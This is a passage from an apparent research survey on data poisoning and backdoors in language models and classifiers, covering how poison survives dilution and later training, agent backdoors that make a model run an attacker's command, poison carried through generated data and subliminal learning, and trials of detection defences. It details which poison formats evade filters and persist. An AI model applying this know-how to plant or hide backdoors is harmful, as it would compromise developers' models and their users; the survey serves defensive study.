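L is the share of the poisoned behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for the model to learn to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The task makes up much more of each example than the trigger, which is a single name, so a is much smaller than c.

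For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and nothing else, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In an experiment with these numbers of examples, the behaviour was answering in German, and adding matched clean examples raised the success rate from 0% to 72%. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and neither did replacing the matched examples with general instruction data.

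Under the formula, a backdoor also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) no matter how much clean data there is. In the same experiment, the minimum was about 500. Very heavy dilution weakened the backdoor again, once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

Clarke and colleagues used only the image classifier and two small language models, and they didn't test pretraining. Where the effect occurs, an operator who checks one contributor's records by training a trial model on them alone may find nothing wrong, even though the same records would plant a backdoor once pooled with others.

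### Backdoors that make an agent act

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor's trigger makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, or a company name in an ordinary file path, which may already be on the victim's computer.

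Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them as agents on clean data. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. With a single attempt, the figures were 50.9% and 1.8%.

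With far fewer documents, the attack almost disappeared. These are the results for the rare string, with dataset sizes matched to the models and one run in each cell:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

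With the file path as the trigger, 250 documents also produced no successes at any model size, and 2,500 produced none in the two smaller models. These results show that 250 documents isn't a general threshold for poisoning a language model. They don't refute the gibberish result, because Hu and colleagues planted a harder behaviour and measured it after extensive clean training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs directly after pretraining.

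It is unclear whether this backdoor also needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate neither stayed constant nor fell steadily as the dataset grew. Chance could account for much of that, since the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20% across three runs of the largest model at a 0.1% poison rate.

### What later training removes

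Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually apply instruction tuning and then *preference training*, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. For agents, a further stage may reward the model for completing tasks. Any of these stages could remove a backdoor without the developer knowing it was there.

The gibberish backdoor survived instruction tuning and preference training in Zhang and colleagues' models, which still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. The backdoor for harmful requests didn't survive the same training. With the trigger present, the chatbots were no more likely than unpoisoned ones to give unsafe answers, although their answers often became incoherent.

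Souly and colleagues weakened their German backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. Choosing these examples required knowing that the attacker wanted German answers. When they instead continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they had too few cases to find a pattern.

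Instruction tuning also removed much of the shift in brand preferences, especially in larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift fell from 19 points to 2.6. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference this small may be noise. None of the shift remained in that model when the poisoned texts lacked labels such as "User" and "Assistant" that would make them look like conversations.

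Zhang and colleagues, however, found lasting preference shifts in models with up to 7 billion parameters, after preference training as well as instruction tuning. They used the same measure but spread their poison over dozens of comparisons instead of concentrating it on one. Their models also trained on more text and used different fine-tuning data. Neither study shows which of these differences led to the different results.

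Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was the most durable. When the file path was the trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the final stage. The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues' brand preferences showed the opposite trend.

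The result depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poison. The 92.7% came from documents that described the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations achieved 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in later training easily overwrite a learned pattern of response, but don't correct false information the model has learned about what a situation requires. That might also explain why brand preferences faded, since Graf and colleagues' texts were questions with answers. It doesn't explain the gibberish backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues also taught through sample conversations.

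Later training may remove a behaviour mainly when the training examples cover the situation in which the behaviour occurs. Safety training covers harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues' examples covered German answers, but ordinary training data would never contain the gibberish trigger. If so, a developer can't rely on routine later training to remove a backdoor whose purpose is unknown.

### Effects that depend on the rate, and open cases

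General degradation does depend on the poison rate. The loss of accuracy on clean text follows the power law that Halder and colleagues measured, so adding clean data reduces it. The rate may also matter in preference training. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. However, a threshold found in a single dataset could equally be a minimum number of poisoned examples rather than a minimum share, and only experiments with datasets of different sizes can show which it is.

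The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the data, about one-fortieth of their share in the largest test. The results so far give no sign that dilution would prevent the attack at that scale, but they don't rule it out. Souly and colleagues also didn't put their 250-document models through realistic later training. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which persisted through such training with about 2.4 times as many poisoned tokens.

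These experiments also did not test whether repeating poisoned documents is as effective as adding different ones. This is important for blends, because a source's blending weight can make the model read it several times. If a curated source contains 25 poisoned documents and the model reads it ten times, the model encounters poison 250 times, but in only 25 different documents. Graf and colleagues' models learned preferences from 40 texts repeated many times, which suggests that repetition has some effect. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, however, repeating the poisoned examples had no effect without clean examples for contrast.

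The point in training at which a model sees the poison may also matter. Many developers now give high-quality sources more weight in a separate phase near the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows whether poison persists differently in that phase. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that late poison has less clean training after it to erase it, but that the low learning rate at that stage weakens its effect.

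## Experiments on poison carried over into generated data

In the experiments described so far, attackers put poison directly into a model's training data. Many blends now include text that another model wrote or rewrote, so poison in one dataset can reach another that the attacker never touched. A poisoned model may repeat the poison when it writes new records. A clean model that rewrites a web page in better prose may keep poison that the page contained. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small *student* model on the answers of a larger *teacher*, and the student may learn whatever the teacher learned from poison.

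### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, considered a developer who collects questions, has a poisoned model answer them and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker can't choose the questions. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the records used to fine-tune Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the *infection rate*, the share of generated answers that contained the poison.

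Existing attacks worked on the poisoned model but seldom spread to the data it generated. One attack, which taught the model a false value for the mathematical constant e, succeeded in 84% of tests. But the false value appeared in only 1.1% of the generated answers, the highest rate of any standard attack. For five existing types of backdoor, the rate never exceeded 0.45%. A poisoned model produces the poison only when a question touches on the poisoned topic or contains the trigger, and few questions do, whatever the poison rate. Among 4.3 million questions from public datasets, at most 0.24% in any dataset concerned the poisoned topics.

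The Virus Infection Attack gets around this by placing the attacker's text inside ordinary answers on other subjects, so that the model learns to insert it almost anywhere. With the poison rate still at 2%, one version reached infection rates of 62–88% on three tasks, and another, which blended the text more smoothly into its surroundings, reached 14–58%. When Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models on one another's output, ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first generation, while theirs kept working. The infection rate somewhat overstates the harm because it also counts answers that correct the poison, such as those that gave the false value of e but added that it was really the value of π.

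This poison is written in plain words, so an operator who knows the false claim can search for it. For operators who don't know it, Liang and colleagues tried a detector that looks for sudden jumps in perplexity within a record. It caught 87% of crude insertions but only 29% of smoother ones, and wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean records. In a set of 5,000 records where 100 contain smoother insertions, it would flag 29 poisoned records and about 670 clean ones. Counting repeated sentences might work better, since the attack used only three wordings for each task and some recurred in thousands of answers on unrelated subjects.

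### Students of a poisoned teacher

Poison spreads more easily if the attacker can guess what the developer will ask the poisoned model. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher on 10,000 examples. In 25 of these, a summary of a product review contained an advertisement for an invented company. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other questions. The advertisement appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's review summaries and 76.9% of the student's, but never in other tasks. Neither model did noticeably worse on standard benchmarks.

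Review summaries were one of the student's ten tasks and accounted for about 500 questions. At the teacher's rate, roughly 350 of the answers would have contained the advertisement, so the poison rate would have risen from 0.25% in the teacher's data to about 7% in the student's.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The evidence is weak in the review task, where results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, but stronger in another experiment that spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. In that experiment, the advertisement appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's on tasks that neither model had trained on.

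Perplexity filters, bias detectors and language model raters didn't reliably catch the poisoned examples, which the researchers had refined to look unbiased to an automated rater. A search for the company's name would have found the advertisements, but an operator would need a reason to search for it.

### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages to improve their quality before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects poisoned pages. They inserted four kinds of poison into web documents that had passed a standard quality filter, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

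| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting thus happens to filter out most artificial-looking poison. If an attacker needs 250 gibberish documents in the final data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, they would have to put about 21,000 into the rewriting step. For 250 brand claims, about 380 would be enough. The protection disappears if the operator also keeps the original pages in the blend. It may also be weaker against triggers that look like normal text, such as the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used.

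A filter that judges style will probably pass the surviving claims, because they now read like an encyclopaedia. Catching them requires checking whether they are true. Rewriting may still weaken their effect, because only 34.3% of the documents kept the claim in its question-and-answer form. That form had helped brand preferences survive instruction tuning in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

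In the cases so far, a reader who knew what to look for could have found the poison. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a model a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text, saying that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

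Gisler and colleagues found that a biased model can pass on its preference by rewriting clean documents. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from an unbiased model. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

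A filter that reads one record at a time may find nothing wrong with poisoned generated data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number a biased teacher model had written with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred overall. The effect remained at 40–92% of its original size in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. In these cases, part of the signal was in the statistics of the whole dataset. If a clean version of the same generator is available, an operator might notice unusual frequencies by comparing its output with the data.

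### How closely the two models must be related

Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer through numbers when teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns that shift from the data. Part of the direction is specific to each model, so the shift has less effect in a different model.

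Tang and colleagues showed that the effect can occur without a shared base model, though it is much weaker. They trained students under many settings and counted the runs in which a student preferred the animal more than every control student did. The controls were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives those runs' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
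|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors and skills as well as preferences. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8% when it had the same base model as its teacher. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

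Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. They found no effect when they trained all the parameters. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one case, 50% of a student model's answers named wolves with the training prompt but only 13% did without it, compared with 9% before training.

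*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first of these limits depends on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. An operator who generates more data from a biased model related to their own may therefore make the problem worse, and a small trial run could miss it.

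### Preferences that cross between model families

Preferences pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Phantom Transfer* with short answers to everyday requests. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and removed every answer in which keyword rules or a judge model detected the preference. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite country about half the time after training on the remaining answers from Google's Gemma 3, but almost never after training on clean answers.

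None of eleven defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. In the main tests, filters caught at most 5.8% of poisoned records, about the same share as they flagged in clean data, even when a judge model was given the target and the method. Paraphrasing every answer with another model helped in some cases. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, but for the United Kingdom the effect was higher afterwards. A backdoor version, in which mentioning Ronald Reagan made models favour Catholicism, also survived filtering and paraphrasing.

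The poison may be easier to detect than these results suggest. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. One answer that the judge removed listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and the paraphrasing model changed this to "trash bags". Many such British expressions together could reveal the target, though a single one proves nothing. An operator may therefore be able to recognise a suspect dataset without knowing which records to delete.

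Dilution also seems to weaken poison in generated data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect followed the poison rate rather than the count. They tested this with one target and one student model. Most of their other training sets consisted entirely of the biased teacher's answers, so they are a poor guide to blends where such answers are a small share.

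### Tracing a record after rewriting

A rewritten record has two origins, the original document and the model that rewrote it. Searching the original data for matching phrases may fail because the wording has changed, so tracing a false claim requires a stored link to the original document. If the rewriting model added a hidden preference, the operator has to investigate that model instead of the original document. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the generating model for unwanted traits. The provenance record should name the generating model's base model, since hidden traits pass most easily to a closely related model.

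Text that a poisoned model wrote from scratch has no original document. The poison came from that model's training data, which may belong to another company. Deleting the poison from that data doesn't remove the text the model has already generated.

Generated text also undermines guarantees that depend on counting poisoned records or dishonest sources. Certificates based on voting assume that one poisoned record affects one part of the pool. In Chaudhari and colleagues' distillation experiment, 25 poisoned records became roughly 350, which could fall into many parts. Ten honest vendors that all generate their data with the same poisoned model aren't independent sources, so a filter that keeps sources that agree with the majority could accept all ten.

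## Trials of methods for finding poisoned records

Practical detectors differ mainly in their assumptions about poisoned records. Some rely on the records looking unusual, while others rely on them making the model less accurate or standing out in its internal representations. A trial is most informative when the attacker knows the defence and can try to violate its assumption, but in most of the trials below the attacker didn't know the defence.

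### Removing outliers

An outlier filter scores every record by how unusual it is and discards those with the highest scores. It needs only the pool. The reasoning is that poison resembling the clean data would hardly change the model, so an attacker has to use records that look different. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters on binary classifiers.

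| What the filter measures | Why coordinated poison can pass |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average record of the same class | A few poisoned records barely move the average, so the attacker can predict the cutoff and stay inside it |
| The same distance, but only along the line between the two class averages | As above |
| How badly a model trained on the whole pool fits the record | The model has more reason to fit a group of similar records than a single odd one |
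| How far the record departs from the main patterns of variation in the pool | A group of similar records can become one of those patterns |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest other record | Poisoned records can be one another's neighbours |

Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class, while the attacker could add only 3% poison. Koh and colleagues first tried older attacks, none of which got past the filters. They then designed three new attacks in which the attacker knew the operator's training procedure, the clean data and the test records, and chose poison that stayed within the filters' limits. Against every filter, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

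The attacks worked because the poisoned records were coordinated. Outlier filters suit accidental errors, which occur independently, but an attacker can choose poisoned records that make each other look normal. The attacker loses little by bunching them up. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common types of classifier, copies of just two records, one from each class, can achieve any effect that a varied set of poisoned records can achieve within fixed limits. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't solve this, since the copies can differ slightly.

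A contributor to a real pool would rarely know the rest of the data and the test set. The attacks also aimed to degrade the model's overall accuracy, and an operator with a clean test set would be unlikely to miss an error rate of 24%. The poisoned text records were lists of word counts that didn't have to match any grammatical sentence, so a human reader might have spotted some of them. Still, the results show that a filter's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who plan around it.

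### Measuring the effect on validation error

An operator can judge a record by its effect on a model rather than by its appearance. The operator trains one model without the record and another with it, then compares their errors on a validation set. If the record clearly increases the error, the operator rejects it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a related approach, which searches for the set of records whose removal gives the highest accuracy on clean validation data.

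These tests need validation records that the operator trusts, and they assume that the poison does measurable harm on those records. That assumption holds for poison that degrades the model generally but not for a backdoor, because the validation set almost never contains the trigger. Testing records one at a time also misses poison that needs many records to work, like the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, where removing any single document would probably have changed nothing. It is also infeasible for a large language model, which would have to be retrained once for each of 100 million documents.

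Baracaldo and colleagues proposed in 2017 to group records by origin, such as a sensor, a user account or a contributor, and test each group. The operator trains a model with and without each group, and drops a group if the model does better without it. A pool with ten contributors then needs only ten extra training runs, and the effect of a group is easier to measure than that of one record. The method assumes that the recorded origins are correct and that the poison is concentrated in a few groups. It can also fail when a dishonest contributor supplies useful data along with the poison. If a bank falsifies half of its records, leaving it out also removes the honest half, which might make the model worse overall. The leave-one-out check in the ten-party pool, which measured something slightly different, also couldn't tell the dishonest party from the honest ones.

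### Inspecting a trained model's representations

As a neural network processes a record, each layer computes a list of numbers called a *representation*. If a trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, training should make the trigger prominent in these representations. Poisoned images that look ordinary may therefore have unusual representations.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poison. The operator first trains a network on the suspect pool. For each label, the operator then takes the representations R(xᵢ) of all records with that label, computes their average R̄, and subtracts it from each. The next step is to find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. The outlier score of record i is

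τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The operator removes the records with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Suppose 95 clean records lie near 0 along v and five poisoned records lie near 10. The average is 0.5, so a clean record scores about 0.25 and a poisoned one about 90.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the separation is good enough. Let ε be the share of poisoned records among those with a given label, μ_D and μ_W the average clean and poisoned representations, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The method reliably separates the two groups if

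‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 77σ apart at ε = 0.1%. The method may work with less separation, but the guarantee's requirement gets harder to meet as poison becomes rarer, because a few records hardly affect the direction of greatest variation.

The trials used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. The attacker added 250 images with a small mark and a false label. In eight trials, the method left between 0 and 57 of these images in the data, and retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's. The trial with 57 images left was the one in which the backdoor had initially worked least well. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, so it needed the learned representations.

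The operator has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the method removes one and a half times that many records for every label. If the operator correctly guesses 250, the method removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean, which is a false positive rate of at least 7%.

The attackers in Tran and colleagues' tests took no account of the defence. Poisoned records are harder to find from their representations when the attacker uses clean-label poisoning. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which spectral signatures were used to look for 100 poisoned images among 800. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method flagged were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones. The method failed because the representations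 of the poisoned images were too close to those of clean images in the same class.

*Activation clustering* also inspects representations. It uses those in the network's final layer to divide the records with each label into two clusters, then flags the smaller cluster as poison. Coordinated poisoned records defeat outlier filters, but because they resemble one another, they may form a cluster of their own. The method assumes that they do, and that the smaller cluster isn't just an unusual kind of clean record.

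Later methods tried to detect smaller differences between clean and poisoned records. SPECTRE estimates how the representations of clean records vary and rescales the data so that smaller departures become visible. FLARE combines evidence from all the hidden layers, because poison may stand out in only some of them. Confusion Training adds clean records with random wrong labels during training. These labels contradict the genuine patterns, so the network fails to fit clean records but still fits the poisoned ones.

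*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on four clean-label backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Narcissus designs a trigger without knowing the training set, and the three Wicked attacks choose which images to poison for the greatest effect. The table shows the attack success rate after each method cleaned the data, along with the lowest accuracy on clean images across the four attacks.

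| Method | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90% |
| Confusion Training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated the Narcissus backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three, so an operator who had tested it only on Narcissus would have badly overestimated its effectiveness. FLARE stopped all four backdoors, but the model trained on the remaining data was wrong about half the time. None of these results depended on the attacker knowing which method the operator would use.

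### Comparing the pool with a trusted set

The usual difficulty with a trusted set is keeping it clean. Zeng and colleagues put a few poisoned records into the trusted set that each of five defences relies on.

| Defence and its task | Result with a clean trusted set | Poison added to the trusted set | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | Finds 99.95% | 1 of 100 | Finds 3.11% |
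| MNTD: tell backdoored models from clean ones | Score of 99.9 (chance is 50) | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Attack succeeds 18.8% of the time | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | Accuracy of 91.2% | 20 of 100 | 81.8% |

The researchers used standard attacks to create the poison and placed it in the trusted set themselves. An attacker who knew how the operator chose trusted records could target them.

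Accidental contamination of a random sample is mainly a problem for small pools with a lot of poison. If 1% of a pool is poisoned and an operator draws 100 records at random, the chance of getting at least one poisoned record is 63%. If only 250 documents in 100 million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.25% chance of containing one.

Checking the sample by eye helps against false labels, which people are good at noticing, but much less against clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned records have correct labels. According to Han and colleagues, the 48 professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisoned images.

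Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset within the poisoned pool. It divides the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, on the assumption that poison shifts the distribution of the data. They report that the subsets it selected were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks. Finding all the poisoned records is harder than picking out some clean ones, and Meta-Sift was less effective when Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse to do this. The 1,000 most suspicious images, which they discarded, included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones.

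SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, also uses confirmed examples of poison. The operator needs a network that places similar images close together, which Han and colleagues trained on a separate image collection. The operator also needs a few records that somebody has carefully verified. Each verified record j has a value gⱼ, which is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that record i is poisoned is a weighted average of these values:

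ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the records' representations, sim measures their similarity, and τ, a constant learned in advance, sets how much more weight the most similar verified records get. The operator removes record i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. Because the method doesn't train anything on the verified records, it can work with very few of them.

On CIFAR-10, 22 verified images were enough for SAGE: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Against three attacks that each tried to get one chosen image misclassified, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and wrongly removed about 270 to 510 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.6–1.0%. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still cut the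 success rate from 30% to 10%. Against the four backdoors in the earlier table, SAGE reduced the success rate to 13–46% and kept clean accuracy at 93% or higher.

The verified clean images had to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, the number of clean images removed rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. A hospital group that verified records from only its largest hospital might similarly remove more clean records of patients from its other hospitals.

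SAGE works only after someone has found the first poisoned records, so it suits an investigation better than routine screening. The attackers in these trials didn't know about SAGE. Han and colleagues leave tests against attackers who do know about it for later work, and they expect the greatest danger to come from an attacker who makes the poisoned records less alike. That would undermine the method's central assumption that poisoned records are similar, though it might also make the poison less effective.

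### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

When checks on the data find nothing, the operator can examine the model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work on this in a programme called TrojAI, which started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on collections of models, some of which contained backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches.

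*Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had similar models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that makes the model behave as if it had seen a trigger. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

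Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took considerable effort. The programme also came across natural backdoors, like those Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a known backdoor without damaging the model. They are most pessimistic about large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search.

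The testers had already planted the backdoors, so these rounds didn't test the detectors against an attacker who studied a particular detector and responded to it. The programme also mostly excluded the search for poisoned records. A detector of this kind can warn a data operator that something went wrong in the pool or the training process, but it doesn't identify the records responsible.

### Trials on data for language models

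Developers of language models already filter crawled text, mainly for quality. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering also removes poison. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a public service that generates faulty text and code for website owners to serve to AI crawlers. They checked a sample by hand and found that 68% of the documents contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. They then ran the text through reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines and compared it with genuine material.

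| Material | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The crawl's rates were low partly because only 28% of it was in English. Most of the faulty text that the pipelines removed had failed one rule about how many words must contain a letter, and this rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A quality classifier trained to recognise educational pages gave the faulty text a slightly higher average score than ordinary filtered web text. The filters for StarCoder2, a set of code models, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub.

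These pipelines check a document's form but not whether its content is correct. Language models weren't a reliable substitute for human checkers either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human judgements, while the human annotators scored 0.92 for agreement with one another. The study also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and each survived at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart. None of these results required poison tailored to a particular pipeline, although the pipelines' workings are public.

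Anomaly filters have done little better on fine-tuning data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports tests on poisoned examples offered as training data for improving benchmark scores. One filter flagged text with high perplexity, and another flagged examples that a partly trained model fitted badly. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others.

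The poison looked more ordinary than the clean data. A standard measure of detectors, the AUROC, is the probability that a random poisoned record gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. The filter based on fit had an AUROC of 0.029 in one dataset and 0.000 in the other two, so almost every poisoned example scored below almost every clean one. An operator who had flagged the least suspicious records would have caught nearly all the poison, but they would have to know to do this in advance, and an attacker could then make the poison a little less smooth.

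*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar results for examples contributed by the public. Three anomaly detectors and a language model judge missed all the poison in most configurations, and the better ones found up to 40%. The poisoned examples were fluent, relevant and harmless in content. Both studies seem to have tested existing filters on poison that hadn't been tuned to evade them, so an attacker who knew the filters should evade them at least as often.

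Conspicuous poison is much easier to find. Draganov and colleagues, whose hidden preferences survived every filter, first tested the filters on a standard backdoor triggered by a nonsense word. A comparison of word frequencies and a language model judge each found all of the poisoned records. The judge also wrongly flagged 6% of the clean records, while the word comparison flagged none. Against the hidden preferences, even a classifier trained on confirmed poison of the same kind stopped only one of four attacks. In that test the defender knew the attack, the reverse of Koh and colleagues' experiment.

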